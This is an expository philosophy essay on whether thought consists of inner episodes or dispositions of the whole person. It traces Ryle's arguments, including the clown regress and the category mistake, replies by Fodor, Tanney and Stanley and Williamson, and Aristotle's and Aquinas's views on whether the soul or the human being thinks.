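# Does the whole person think, or an inner part? Ryle's challenge to theories of thought as inner episodes

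## What the dispute is about: episodes, dispositions and who has them

Philosophers of mind disagree about what thoughts and beliefs are. Take a skater who believes that the ice on a pond is thin. One view is that the skater has something inside, an event or a stored item, that represents the ice as thin and helps cause the skater to warn others and skate carefully. The rival view is that believing the ice is thin just is being ready to warn others, skate carefully, feel nervous near the middle and so on, and that this readiness belongs to the skater as a whole. Gilbert Ryle gave the second view its best-known defence in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Wilfrid Sellars, Peter Geach and Jerry Fodor each defended something inner against him, but they differed about what it was. The dispute was first about people, and philosophers have since extended it to brains, chess programs and language models.

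### Believing and thinking

Someone who believes that Paris is in France goes on believing it while asleep. Believing something does not require reflecting on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and an adult can have in mind only a few of the vast number of things they believe, such as that people have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. Thinking a thought, by contrast, happens at a particular time. You might realise at ten past four that you left the oven on, and be thinking about something else by a quarter past.

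Researchers call a belief "occurrent" while it is at the front of someone's mind and "standing" when it is not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief may be occurrent as she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. Later, when she is thinking about other things, she still has it as a standing belief.

Ryle found the same difference in grammar. We can say that a man ran for two minutes, stopped, and started again after a rest, but not that he knew something in this way. The philosopher Ullin Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, restates the point in linguists' terms. "Jane is swimming" reports something going on now, "Jane swims" reports what she does from time to time, and verbs like "know" have only the second use. Place adds that the grammar probably reflects a real difference between things that go on for a time and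 things that persist unchanged.

If he is right, the grammar is good evidence that a standing belief is not an event. But it is no evidence that the belief is a readiness to act, because a stored item would also persist through the night.

### The basic terms

A disposition is a standing readiness to act, feel or react in certain ways under certain conditions. Ryle's first examples are the brittleness of glass and the solubility of sugar. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if something struck it, which can be true even if nothing ever does. Ryle calls dispositions like brittleness single-track because they show themselves in more or less one way.

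Most of the dispositions that interest Ryle are multi-track, meaning that they show in many different kinds of act and reaction. Even hardness is a little like this, since a hard object resists bending, gives out a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. In people, the variety has no obvious limit. Jane Austen could not convey Elizabeth Bennet's particular kind of pride by describing one thing Elizabeth tends to do, so she showed it in a whole novel's worth of situations. Ryle treats belief the same way. A man who believes that the ice is thin says so, agrees when others say so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders and pictures what might happen. If he tells everyone that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge, calls his children away from the middle and watches the life-belts, he has his doubts, however often he tells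 himself that it will hold.

Ryle thinks philosophers miss this because they expect each verb to have its own special activity. A baker can be baking, but a solicitor is never "solicitoring". He drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures. Anyone who insisted that he must also perform a separate act of solicitoring would have to suppose that he does it behind locked doors. Ryle thinks theorists have made the same mistake about believing, by supposing that it is a hidden act.

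Someone who holds that belief is a disposition can also hold that something inside the person explains it. Ryle compares a statement like "John knows French" to a season ticket. It entitles its holder to expect that John will understand the telegram he has just read, but it does not describe any event, hidden or otherwise. Why John has the disposition is a separate question, just as it is a separate question why glass is brittle, which its molecular structure explains. Place treats the question about John as a scientific one on which Ryle took no position in his published work. But Place also passes on oral testimony that Ryle agreed with his colleague Henry Price, who thought that some mental dispositions might have no underlying structure. That claim is much bolder, and a dispositional theory of belief does not need it.

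An inner episode is an event that happens inside a thinker at a particular time, such as silently judging "this will bear my weight" before stepping onto the ice. The episode is supposed to help cause what the thinker then says or does. Ryle accepts that people talk to themselves silently and do sums in their heads, but he denies that believing consists in such events, and he argues that intelligent action cannot always need one beforehand.

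The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* divides the sentence "Roshini believes that snow is white" into a subject (Roshini), an attitude (believing) and a proposition (that snow is white). The proposition gives the content, and someone else might have a different attitude to it, such as hope or doubt. A mental representation is an inner item that has content, roughly as a note on the fridge reading "no milk" has content. The note keeps its content overnight while nobody reads it, which is why a stored representation, unlike a passing episode, is a natural candidate for a standing belief.

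Both sides accept that beliefs have content. Ryle says that the shudders, the warnings and the wary skating "hang together on a common propositional hook", meaning that the words "thin ice" would appear in a description of each. But his account includes no inner item that carries this content. The contemporary philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts the two views in a passage that Downes quotes with approval. Dispositionalists hold that a person believes something by having the relevant pattern of dispositions, in behaviour, conscious experience and thought. According to representationalists, a person believes something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in that person's thinking.

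### The doctrine Ryle attacked

Ryle's target was a picture of the mind that he called the official doctrine and traced chiefly to Descartes. It holds that a human being has a body, which is in space, obeys mechanical laws and can be observed by anyone, and a mind, which is outside space and mechanical law and can be observed only by its owner. Each person therefore lives through two histories, a public one of what happens in and to the body and a private one of what happens in the mind. The owner knows the private history directly and cannot be mistaken about at least part of it, though Ryle notes that Freud's work had forced some exceptions. Everyone else must infer it, with little certainty, from what the body does.

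According to the official doctrine, verbs such as "know", "believe", "hope" and "dread" report particular events in a person's hidden mental history, or tendencies for such events to occur. The doctrine therefore already allows for dispositions, provided that they are dispositions to have private episodes. Ryle disagrees about what belief is a disposition *to do*, and he includes skating warily on thin ice and warning others as much as anything silent.

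Ryle objects that if mental verbs worked as the doctrine requires, no teacher, biographer or friend could find out whether they had used one correctly. Yet people routinely use these verbs of one another, mostly correctly, and know how to correct their mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, the objection also counts against modern theories on which mental verbs report computations or events in the nervous system, since these too are hidden from nearly everyone who uses the verbs.

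That extension is harder to accept. People used the word "water" well for thousands of years before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, so people can use a word well without knowing the nature of the thing it stands for. The complaint is strongest where no outside observer could ever check the hidden thing, which is true of the mind in the official doctrine but not of a brain.

Ryle called the doctrine "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and admitted that the name was abusive. Place thinks it unfair to Descartes, a practising anatomist whose physiology no longer included a soul that keeps the body alive. Descartes used considerations about what a person can know to argue that mind and body are distinct, and his argument does not involve an animating spirit.

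### The visitor and the University

Ryle thought the official doctrine was wrong in principle, not just in detail. He called the error a category mistake, which means treating something as belonging to one logical kind when it belongs to another.

Ryle's main illustration is a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way in which the things he has already seen fit together, not another building. Ryle thinks that the followers of Descartes made the same mistake about minds. They looked for the mind as a further thing behind what people say, do and feel, and ended up describing a second machine inside the body, invisible and weightless but still pushing and pulling. He compares this to saying that one has bought a left-hand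 glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Ryle accepts that there are minds and mental processes, such as doing long division and making a joke. He objects to counting mental processes alongside physical ones as a second set of the same sort of thing.

Place finds the University example "hardly illuminating", because the visitor has only failed to see that the colleges are parts of a whole. He also points out that by 1954, in *Dilemmas*, Ryle had stopped claiming that the word "category" had an exact meaning. The first criticism seems fair, because a belief is not made up of acts as a university is made up of colleges. Ryle's cricket example suits his purpose better. A newcomer to the game sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and asks which player supplies the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, rather than a further job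 on the field. If Ryle is right, a belief likewise shows in how someone does other things. Both examples explain his charge that we make a category mistake about minds, but they don't prove it, and Ryle himself says that he still has to.

### Two questions, and how the answers combine

The dispute involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is what kind of thing a thought or belief is, such as an event, a disposition or a stored representation. The second is what has the thought or belief. This bearer might be the whole person, an immaterial mind, a brain or part of a brain.

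Ryle holds that belief is a disposition and that the person has it. He says it is a mistake to speak of someone's mind knowing or choosing something, because it is the person who knows and chooses. He compares this to saying that my eyes see or my nose smells something, when I am the one who sees and smells. But he warns that the comparison is imperfect, because eyes and noses are organs, while "my mind" refers only to what I am able and inclined to do.

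Whether thoughts are episodes or dispositions and whether the person or an inner part has them are separate questions. Dancing is an event that includes muscle contractions in the legs, but only the dancer dances. Similarly, someone could hold that thoughts are events and that only a person has them, which is roughly the position of Sellars and Geach. Sellars, an American philosopher, argued that people came to speak of inner thoughts much as scientists come to speak of unobserved particles, and Geach, a British logician, defended acts of judgement against Ryle in *Mental Acts* (1957). Fodor, the leading defender of representationalism, held that a person believes something by having an inner sentence with that content that plays the right functional role. Schwitzgebel agrees with Ryle on both questions. Moore and Botterill's *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) describes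 his theory as reviving the dispositional account by adding conscious and cognitive responses to the list of what a believer is disposed to, although Ryle's example of the shuddering skater suggests that the list was never purely behavioural.

| Position | What kind of thing? | What has it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Cartesian view | Episodes in a private history | An inner, immaterial mind |
| Sellars and Geach | Inner episodes | The person |
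| Ryle and Schwitzgebel | Dispositions | The person |
| Fodor | Stored representations with a causal role | The representation is in a part; the person believes by means of it |

Some of the rows describe compatible views. Sellars and Geach are chiefly concerned with having a thought at a particular moment, while the dispositional account is strongest on standing belief. One person could consistently accept an episodic theory of the first and a dispositional theory of the second. In Fodor's row, the claim that a representation is in someone's brain does not imply that the brain believes anything.

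### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

Many summaries of the subject classify Ryle as a behaviourist, and he predicted that the general trend of his book would "undoubtedly, and harmlessly" attract the label. Behaviourism began as a rule that psychologists should rely on observations that several people could check, not on introspection. Ryle credits this programme with helping to make the two-histories story look like a myth. But he says the early behaviourists were wrong, both those who took thinking to be nothing but complicated noises and movements and those who believed in an inner life but excluded it from their research.

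In philosophy, "behaviourism" usually means the stronger claim that a statement about the mind can be translated without loss into statements about what someone would do in various circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Ryle firmly denies that he held this view. The list of things a believer would do is endless. Any particular translation fails once the circumstances change a little, and repairing it may require mentioning the person's other mental states. Ryle's own lists include imaginings, which other people may be unable to observe. In later work he spoke of avoiding both the "Category-howler of Behaviourism" and that of Cartesianism.

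Place still calls Ryle a behaviourist, but of a British kind rooted in the philosophy of language. His reason is Ryle's doctrine that everyday psychological words exist mainly to help people describe and explain what *other* people say and do. Place accepts that Ryle leaves room for private events such as pains, mental images and silent arithmetic, but thinks Ryle was embarrassed by this concession and played it down.

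Much of the disagreement over whether Ryle was a behaviourist is about what "behaviourism" means. If it means that there is nothing to the mind except movements an onlooker could film, he was not a behaviourist. The one substantive disagreement is whether he thought that a statement about a disposition means the same as a set of "if … then" statements. Place says that he did, and Ryle's remarks about sugar and glass read that way. His remarks about belief fit less easily, because he says that unpacking even "gregarious" would take an infinite series of such statements, and because the things that someone who believes the ice is thin is disposed to do include shuddering and imagining.

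## The clown: can action be intelligent without a prior inner act?

Ryle's best-known argument against inner episodes is about intelligent action rather than belief. He rejected the natural assumption that a person who does something cleverly first works out what to do and then does it. On this view, which he called the intellectualist legend, the cleverness lies in the working out, and the visible movements merely carry out the result. Ryle used the example of a circus clown against this view and argued that it leads to an infinite regress.

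### What the audience admires

The clown falls over much as a clumsy man would, but he does it deliberately, after a lot of rehearsal, at the right moment, where the children can see him and without getting hurt. The audience applauds his skill at seeming clumsy. According to Ryle, they admire the visible fall as an exercise of skill and are not applauding a second performance inside his head.

A film of the clown's fall might look exactly like a film of a clumsy man's fall. Ryle says the camera does not record the clown's skill separately because a skill is a disposition, or several dispositions together, rather than a hidden event that accompanies the fall. It makes no sense to ask whether a disposition is visible or hidden, just as someone's habit of talking loudly is itself neither loud nor quiet.

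Ryle's general account of skill explains how the clown differs from the clumsy man. People act skilfully when they are ready to notice and correct their lapses, to repeat and improve on what works, and to learn from others. Ryle contrasts them with an accurate clock and a circus seal that performs its tricks perfectly, which meet a standard without applying one. If a tall man stood up in front of the children just before the fall, the clown would wait or fall somewhere else, whereas the clumsy man would fall wherever he lost his balance. This difference in what they would do exists even when everybody stays seated.

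Ryle allows that the clown may picture his tumbles. But he might not, and even if he does, the pictured tumbles could be less clever than the real ones, just as sums done silently may be less intelligent than sums done on paper. Ryle concludes that tripping on purpose is a single process, both bodily and mental, and that the clown's falls are workings of his mind because they are his jokes.

The example makes Ryle's view attractive, but it does not refute the legend. Someone could accept everything about the tall man and add that the clown waits *because* he has quickly thought about where the children are. Ryle needs an argument that this cannot be the explanation in every case.

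### The regress

According to the intellectualist legend, cooks must recite recipes to themselves before they cook, and chess players must run through the relevant rules and tactics before they move. Ryle accepts that people often plan, and that a chess player may need time to do it, but he denies that they must plan whenever they act intelligently. People who make good jokes usually can't state any rules for making them, and people avoided bad arguments long before Aristotle set out the rules of correct reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a later example of Ryle's, in which a villager walks to the church without a thought but finds drawing a map of the village a new and different task.

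Defenders of the legend can answer that the joker and the villager do consult rules, only too quickly to notice. Ryle's main argument would block this answer, because speed is no help in finishing an infinite task. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier inner act of planning guided it and made it intelligent.
2. Planning is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
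3. Stupid planning cannot make the act that follows it intelligent, so the planning must be intelligent.
4. By the first premise, intelligent planning needs an earlier act of planning how to plan, and that act must be intelligent too.
5. The same reasoning applies to every earlier act, so an intelligent act would need infinitely many acts of planning before it.
6. Nobody can carry out infinitely many acts of planning before doing something.
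7. People do sometimes act intelligently, so the supposition in the first premise is false.

A defender of the legend could try to stop the series by saying that some planning is intelligent without earlier planning, but then it is hard to see why the clown's tripping can't also be intelligent without earlier planning.

Ryle adds that planning involves choosing the right maxim, or rule of action. Suppose a man sees someone drowning and, as the intellectualist legend requires, calls a moral principle to mind before he swims out. He knows thousands of other principles, including recipes and rules of logic, and his thinking is sensible partly because he thinks of a relevant one. If he needs another principle to tell him which principles are relevant, he will have to select that one sensibly too.

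Ryle's other point is that maxims are general and cannot cover every detail of the situations in which they are applied. A soldier who accepts all the strategic principles of the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz is not yet a shrewd general, because he must also see what those principles require on a particular hill with particular troops. Learning a further maxim about how to apply maxims would not help him, since he would have to apply that one too.

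These two points matter even to someone who gives up the idea that people recite rules to themselves. Even if the rules are stored in memory and nobody considers them, something must still pick out the relevant rule and fit it to the case. Ryle assumes that this takes good sense. If a mechanism without good sense could do it, the regress would end, and the legend's defenders could keep much of what they wanted.

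### Fodor's two answers

Jerry Fodor took Ryle's argument seriously because he thought it applied to nearly all of cognitive psychology. Fodor understood Ryle to be accusing psychologists of mistaking two aspects of one event, such as a clown's fall and its cleverness, for two events, one causing the other. "If this is a mistake, I'm in trouble," Fodor wrote. *Ryle's Regress and Cognitive Science* (Tanney, 2009) examines the reply he gave in *The Language of Thought* (1975).

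Fodor replied that the question "What makes the clowning clever?" has two correct answers, and that neither rules out the other. A conceptual answer says what clever clowning consists in, such as falling on purpose and with good timing. A causal answer says how the clown comes to produce falls like that. Fodor compared this with the slogan that Wheaties, a cereal, is the breakfast of champions. The conceptual answer to what makes it the breakfast of champions is that a fair number of champions eat it. A causal answer might mention the vitamins in the flakes.

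If Fodor is right, Ryle's account of what we mean by "clever" could be perfect and still not show that psychologists are wrong to look for inner causes. Those causes don't have to be ghostly, either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes his position as a middle road between dualism and behaviourism, on which mental states inside an organism help explain what it does but require no mental substance separate from the body.

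Tanney thinks the cereal comparison fails. Champions may eat Wheaties because the company pays them to endorse it or because the champions they admire eat it, in which case the molecules explain nothing. She also imagines a Martian anthropologist who takes a penny to a laboratory to find out why it can buy things. The Martian is looking in the wrong place, because a penny's purchasing power depends on banks and trade, not its metal.

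She is right that a conceptual answer does not guarantee a matching mechanism inside the thing. But payment is a cause too, so her example moves the cause outside the cereal and leaves the causal question in place. There is also good reason to look for some of the causes inside the clown. Whether his fall counts as a joke may well depend on audiences and the customs of the circus, much as a penny's value depends on banks. But his ability to fall without breaking a wrist also depends on his nervous system, and a brain injury could take that ability away even if the circus stayed the same.

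Tanney has a better case against the particular mechanism Fodor proposed, in which a person works out the likely consequences of each available action, ranks them and chooses accordingly. Fodor admitted that rational action does not require this by definition, and that angels might be rational by reflex. But he suggested that something like it might be "empirically necessary" for human beings. Tanney replies that people deliberate this way fairly rarely, that they can do it badly, and that doing it well already requires the rationality Fodor wants to explain. So the fact that people sometimes deliberate is no evidence that a similar process lies behind all their sensible actions.

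She further argues that, since the concept of rational action does not require such a process, it makes no sense to look for a mechanism that carries it out. This doesn't follow. The concept of a clock does not require a pendulum, but it still makes sense to open a clock to see whether it has one. We need evidence to determine whether people contain anything like Fodor's deliberating mechanism, and the cereal comparison provides none.

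It is also doubtful that Ryle meant to answer the causal question. Park (1994), in *Reinterpreting Ryle*, argues that Ryle was explaining what mental words mean, and that he was an "ontological agnostic" who took no position on what minds are. If so, he could accept a causal story about the clown as long as nobody offered it as the meaning of "clever". But on this reading he has less to say against Fodor than many of his followers have wanted.

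### Tying a shoe

Fodor still had to show how an inner process could guide intelligent action without itself needing intelligence. He had sketched an answer in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), seven years before *The Language of Thought*. There he imagines a little man who lives in a person's head and keeps a library there. Stich and Nichols call the paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of how knowledge that people cannot consciously consult might guide what they do.

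When the person sets out to tie a shoe, the little man takes down a book called *Tying One's Shoes*. He reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand, and he presses a button with the same words on it. The button sets off wheels, cogs and levers that make the hand seize the lace. He goes on in this way until he reads the word "end", then puts the book back.

So far this looks like an easy target for Ryle. The little man can read and follow instructions, so he seems to need a mind of his own, perhaps with a still smaller man inside it. But Fodor says that the little man only stands in for mechanisms that psychologists have not yet described, and he admits that he knows of no correct theory that describes them. The way to get rid of the little man is to divide his work among helpers with simpler jobs. Fodor supplies the first three steps below, and the last two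 continue in the same spirit:

1. The little man reads the instruction to take the lace in the left hand. To carry it out alone, he would have to understand the words, recognise a lace and control a hand.
2. He rings a foreman whose only job is to supervise the grasping of shoelaces. The foreman can do this without knowing anything about knots.
3. The foreman has workers under him. One searches the incoming signals for traces of a shoelace, and others bend and straighten the fingers. The workers on the fingers need not know what a shoelace is.
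4. The search for a shoelace is still quite hard, so several simpler workers share it. One of them only compares the brightness of two neighbouring spots and sends a signal if they differ. Another only checks whether enough of these signals come from places that lie along a line.
5. A nerve cell or an electrical switch can make the comparison, because it only has to respond when its input passes a certain level. At the other end of the process, a muscle fibre shortens when a nerve signal reaches it. Neither has to understand anything.

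In Ryle's regress, every act of planning needs as much intelligence as the act it was supposed to explain. In the shoe-tying story, each job needs less intelligence than the one above it, so the series can stop. According to the cognitive scientist Dawson, whom Tanney follows here, this kind of explanation succeeds only if the jobs become simpler at each stage, there is a principled reason for the division to end, and something physical can do the jobs that remain. The five steps show that these conditions can all be met together, but not that the human brain ties shoes this way.

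The book is still no use unless somebody reads it. In *The Language of Thought* Fodor dealt with this by comparing the brain to a computer. A computer translates its programs into a machine language, and its engineers have built it so that each formula in that language corresponds directly to a physical state or operation. Nothing has to read the formula and then decide to obey it. In his review of Fodor's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that "a command to dig goes straight to the shovel". Chess programs illustrate a separate question, which is whether a machine's behaviour always has a matching inner formula behind it.

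Fodor accepted part of Ryle's view. He says the little man's library has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently. If speaking Latin well needed separate instructions, speaking it well in a good way would need still more, and so on forever. The fluent speaker does the same thing as the poor one, only better. Ryle says something very similar about the clown, whose tripping cleverly is not tripping plus some further act.

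Tanney's remaining objection is that a mechanism cannot do what a rule does. When she was very young, she put a cup of milk into a biscuit mixture when the recipe called for a tablespoon. The recipe shows what she did wrong, but a full description of the nerve signals that moved her arm would not, because those signals would follow the laws of nature whichever amount she poured. This is a good reason to distinguish an account of how the clown falls from an account of what makes his fall a good one. It is not an objection to the shoe-tying story, which is meant only to explain how the laces get tied.

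### Opening a door without thinking about it

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson criticised the regress from a different direction in *Knowing How* (2001). They hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing *that* something is the case. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride. Ryle had denied that knowing how reduces to knowing that, and Stanley and Williamson argue that his regress could establish this only with the help of two premises:

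- Anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it.
- Anyone who uses the knowledge that something is so contemplates the proposition that it is so.

If knowing how is a kind of knowing that, then anyone who does anything must contemplate a proposition. But contemplating is also something people do, so it requires contemplating another proposition, which starts a regress.

Stanley and Williamson reply that no single reading makes both premises true. People digest food without knowing how to digest it, so the premise about know-how can be true only of intentional actions. The premise about contemplating is false if contemplating is an intentional action, because someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, usually without thinking about it. If "contemplate" is used more loosely, for whatever happens automatically when someone uses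 knowledge, then contemplating, like digesting, would not need any know-how, and the regress would stop.

This is a strong objection to using the regress to prove that knowing how is never a kind of knowing that, but it does not rescue the intellectualist legend. Ryle's opponents believed that people must contemplate what they know in order to use it. Ryle did not believe this himself and was trying to show that it leads to absurdity. Tanney's defence of Ryle against Fodor contains a reply that also works here. She takes the regress to show that people must be able to act intelligently without deliberating first, like the person who opens the door while thinking of something else.

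A Rylean can also turn the point about Clausewitz against Stanley and Williamson's own theory. Someone who has watched the clown every night for a month may know that his way of falling is a way to fall safely, and still be unable to fall like that. Stanley and Williamson answer such cases by adding that a person who knows how must think of the method in a practical way. But it is hard to explain what thinking of a fall in a practical way is without mentioning the ability to do it. If the explanation must include that ability, then knowing truths does not explain skill, even if skill always involves knowing truths.

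### Causes that do no planning

Ryle concludes that an intelligent performance has "a special procedure or manner, not special antecedents". The regress supports him if "antecedents" means earlier acts of intelligent planning, because some intelligent acts must take place without them. But it doesn't show that intelligent acts can lack inner causes of other kinds. In the shoe-tying story, for example, nerve cells respond to differences in brightness before the hand moves, without planning anything.

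The clown's falls could therefore depend at every moment on inner processes that have no intelligence of their own. Some might even use stored representations of where the children are sitting. Finding such processes would refute the view that inner causes play no part in skill, but it would not show that the skill is a hidden performance. The readiness to wait until the tall man sits down would still be a disposition of the clown himself.

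## The weaver: Aristotle and Aquinas on whether the soul or the human being thinks

Ryle credited the clown's fall to the clown, not to anything inside him. More than two thousand years earlier, Aristotle seems to have made the same point about weavers and builders. In *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), he compares saying that the soul is angry with saying that the soul weaves or builds houses. He thinks it better to say that the human being pities, learns or thinks "with his soul". Many scholars take him to mean that only the human being thinks. But Aristotle often writes as if the soul thinks, and his medieval follower Thomas Aquinas combined the remark about weaving with a theory of inner words.

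### What Aristotle means by a soul

Aristotle's word for soul, *psychē*, covers much more than the mind. Even an oak tree has a soul, because it feeds and grows in an organised way. Sorabji (1974), in *Body and Soul in Aristotle*, explains the soul as a set of capacities, such as those for taking in food, perceiving and thinking. They form a unity because the higher ones depend on the lower. For example, no animal can perceive unless it can also feed, though plants feed without perceiving.

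In his best-known definition, Aristotle calls the soul the form, or "first actuality", of a natural body with organs. A first actuality is an ability that its owner has even when not using it, as someone who knows grammar still knows it while asleep. Aristotle considered this definition only a sketch and thought that a proper account would go through the soul's capacities one by one.

Sorabji remarks that we undeniably have souls of this kind, since we can grow, perceive and think. He also stresses that a form is not a component. In the syllable BA, for example, the order of the letters is not a third letter. Ryle's joke about buying two gloves and a pair of gloves makes much the same point. But Aristotle sometimes adds that the capacity to perceive *explains* an animal's perceiving. Sorabji finds this claim difficult, and Ryle's account of dispositions does not require it.

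If the soul is a set of capacities, saying that the soul gets angry is as odd as saying that my ability to swim is swimming. Sorabji understands the phrase "with his soul" in this way, but he accepts that Aristotle elsewhere uses "soul" for the thing that has the capacities, that is, the person. In that sense it would be harmless to say that the soul thinks.

### An argument about motion

The remark about weaving comes from a chapter on whether the soul moves. Plato had defined the soul as something that moves itself, and Democritus had made it out of round atoms that never keep still. Aristotle agreed that souls make animals move, but he denied that a soul must itself be in motion to do this. He allowed only that it travels with the body, as sailors travel with their ship. He then raised a difficulty, which Carter (2018), in *Does the Soul Weave?*, sets out roughly as follows:

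1. Feeling pain, rejoicing and being afraid are motions.
2. The soul feels pain, rejoices and is afraid.
3. Therefore the soul is in motion.

Aristotle replies that the conclusion does not follow. Even if getting angry is a certain movement of the heart that the soul produces, saying that the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds. He recommends the words "with his soul", but he does not mean that there is motion in the soul. In perception, a motion comes from outside and ends at the soul, while in recollection a motion starts from the soul and goes outwards to the sense organs.

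So Aristotle was mainly denying that the soul moves, and he could have denied that while still believing that the soul thinks. In the English version quoted at the start of this section, Aristotle says that it is "inexact" to call the soul angry and "doubtless better" to speak of the man. In the version that the scholar Christopher Shields uses, the alternative is only "perhaps better", and nothing corresponds to "inexact". The Greek word *isōs* can mean either "perhaps" or a polite "doubtless", but the translator added "inexact", which makes the passage read more like a denial that the soul thinks.

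### Does the soul weave?

On the traditional reading, Aristotle expects his audience to find it absurd that a soul would weave. He infers that souls do not get angry either, and that the human being does both. Carter traces this reading to the ancient commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias and counts Jonathan Barnes among its modern supporters. Barnes's 1971–72 paper, *Aristotle's Concept of Mind*, echoes the title of Ryle's book, and scholars have come to describe Aristotle's passage as "Rylean".

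Barnes's wider account of the soul also resembles Ryle's account of the mind. Yuriev (2023), in *The Study of Aristotle in the Aristotelian Society in the 1970s*, reports that Barnes defined having a soul as being able to feed oneself, perceive, think or move. For Barnes, "soul" is more like "life" or "health" than like "heart" or "brain", and an animal does not consist of a soul and a body as a car consists of bodywork and an engine. If that is right, a soul cannot itself think.

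But Barnes did not read Aristotle as a complete Rylean, because he held that perception and emotion, as Aristotle describes them, have a non-physical component as well as a physical one. Sorabji replies that this mistakes a form for a component. Aristotle says that anger is both a boiling of the blood around the heart and a desire to retaliate. On Sorabji's reading, the desire is related to the boiling as a house's being a shelter is related to its bricks, not as a second ingredient.

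Shields (1988), in *Soul as Subject in Aristotle's De Anima*, argues that Aristotle regards the soul as a subject, a thing to which features and activities belong. Aristotle counted souls as substances, so he could not consistently deny this. In the disputed passage itself, Aristotle says that the soul produces motions and that recollection starts from it. Some interpreters had supposed that, for Aristotle, only something with bodily features could have mental ones. Shields answers that Aristotle's god thinks and has no body.

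Shields also denies that "with his soul" means that the soul is a tool. People type with a typewriter, but they type because of activity in their brains, and he thinks that a human being perceives or thinks because of the soul in the second way. This is a convincing account of the phrase, but the comparison does not help him show that the soul thinks. As he says himself, the individual types, not the brain. The soul could likewise be the subject of something, such as starting a movement, without being what thinks.

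Carter goes further than Shields and argues that, for Aristotle, the soul really does weave. In Aristotle's physics, an action takes place in the thing acted upon, so weaving takes place in the cloth. Similarly, a driver drives a car without driving herself. A weaver's soul could therefore weave, and an angry person's soul could stir up the heart, without the soul's being in motion. This makes good sense of the "suppose" in Aristotle's reply, which the traditional reading tends to skip. But it fits anger better than thinking. In the *Metaphysics*, just after the lines about weaving on which Carter relies, Aristotle says that seeing is in the one who sees and contemplation in the one who contemplates, so thinking does not take place in a separate thing acted upon, as weaving does.

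David Charles, as Carter reports him, thinks instead that we cannot divide weaving into a psychological part and a bodily part, even in thought, and that Aristotle held the same about anger. Charles defends this general approach in his book *The Undivided Self* (2021). On this reading, Aristotle's view is close to Ryle's claim that the clown's tripping is one process, both bodily and mental.

A more recent proposal accepts part of each side's case. Hauser (2024), in *The Status of Souls as Hupokeimena in Aristotle*, argues that souls underlie the mental capacities of animals and people but do not see, desire or think. On this view, Aristotle was writing loosely when he suggested otherwise. He did so often. Carter lists passages where Aristotle says that the soul knows, makes mistakes and feels pleasure. These passages are a difficulty for Hauser but do not refute him, because people often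 use expressions they don't mean literally, as astronomers do when they say that the sun rises.

Hauser's view also fits what Aristotle says a few lines after the remark about weaving. He suggests that an old man with a young man's eye would see as the young man does, so old age affects the body and not the soul. He also says that thinking, loving and hating belong to whatever has the intellect, not to the intellect itself, and that this is why memory and love stop when the whole perishes.

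### An intellect without an organ

In the third book of *On the Soul*, Aristotle seems to favour an inner thinker. He describes the intellect as the part of the soul by which the soul knows and thinks, and he argues that it has no bodily organ. The intellect can think about anything, and a quality of its own would interfere with this. If it were mixed with the body, it would have such qualities, perhaps being warm or cold. He also contrasts the intellect with the senses. A very loud noise leaves us less able to hear quiet ones, but thinking about something highly intelligible leaves us more able to think about less intelligible things.

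Neither argument is strong. The first depends on the assumption that to think of something is to take on its form, so that any form already present would interfere. But a sentence can describe white snow without being white, and the black of its ink doesn't interfere. The second conflicts with ordinary experience, since an hour of hard mathematics can leave people too tired to add up a bill.

Even if the intellect has no organ, it may still be the human being who thinks by means of it. Sorabji notes that, by the end of the work, Aristotle takes all human thinking to involve imagery and hence a bodily process. But in a short and obscure chapter Aristotle also describes a separate, immortal intellect, and later readers disagreed about whether each person has one.

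### Aquinas and the wall

Averroes, a twelfth-century philosopher from Córdoba, concluded that all human beings share a single intellect, which exists separately from their bodies. Each person supplies it with images from perception and memory. When I think about stones, the shared intellect grasps what a stone is using my images of stones. Some teachers in Paris adopted a version of this theory, and Aquinas attacked it in *De unitate intellectus* (*On the Unity of the Intellect*, 1270).

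His starting point is that "this human being understands". He thinks that nobody can sensibly deny it, because we would never have asked about the intellect if we did not understand anything. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. According to Averroes, I understand a stone because the separate intellect takes the form of a stone from images in me.
2. Aristotle says that images are to the intellect as colours are to sight.
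3. When someone looks at a coloured wall, a likeness of its colour is in the viewer's eye. The viewer sees the wall, and the wall sees nothing.
4. In Averroes's theory, my images are in the position of the wall's colours, and the separate intellect is in the position of the viewer.
5. So the intellect understands what is in me, and I understand nothing.
6. But I do understand, so the theory is false.

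A follower of Averroes could object that I am more active than a wall, since I can call up an image of a stone when I want to. But a wall that could change its own colours still would not see them. Siger of Brabant, a Paris master, answered instead that the intellect, though separate in its being, operates within the human being, so we can say that the human being understands. This answer needs a further account of "within", because an activity can take place inside something that does not itself perform it, as when a lodger hums in a house.

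Aquinas also considers whether the intellect might think for me by moving me, as a carpenter moves a saw. In the *Summa Theologiae* he replies that understanding, unlike heating, stays in the one who understands and does not pass into something else, so the intellect could not give me its understanding by acting on me. This reply uses the difference between contemplating and weaving that is a problem for Carter.

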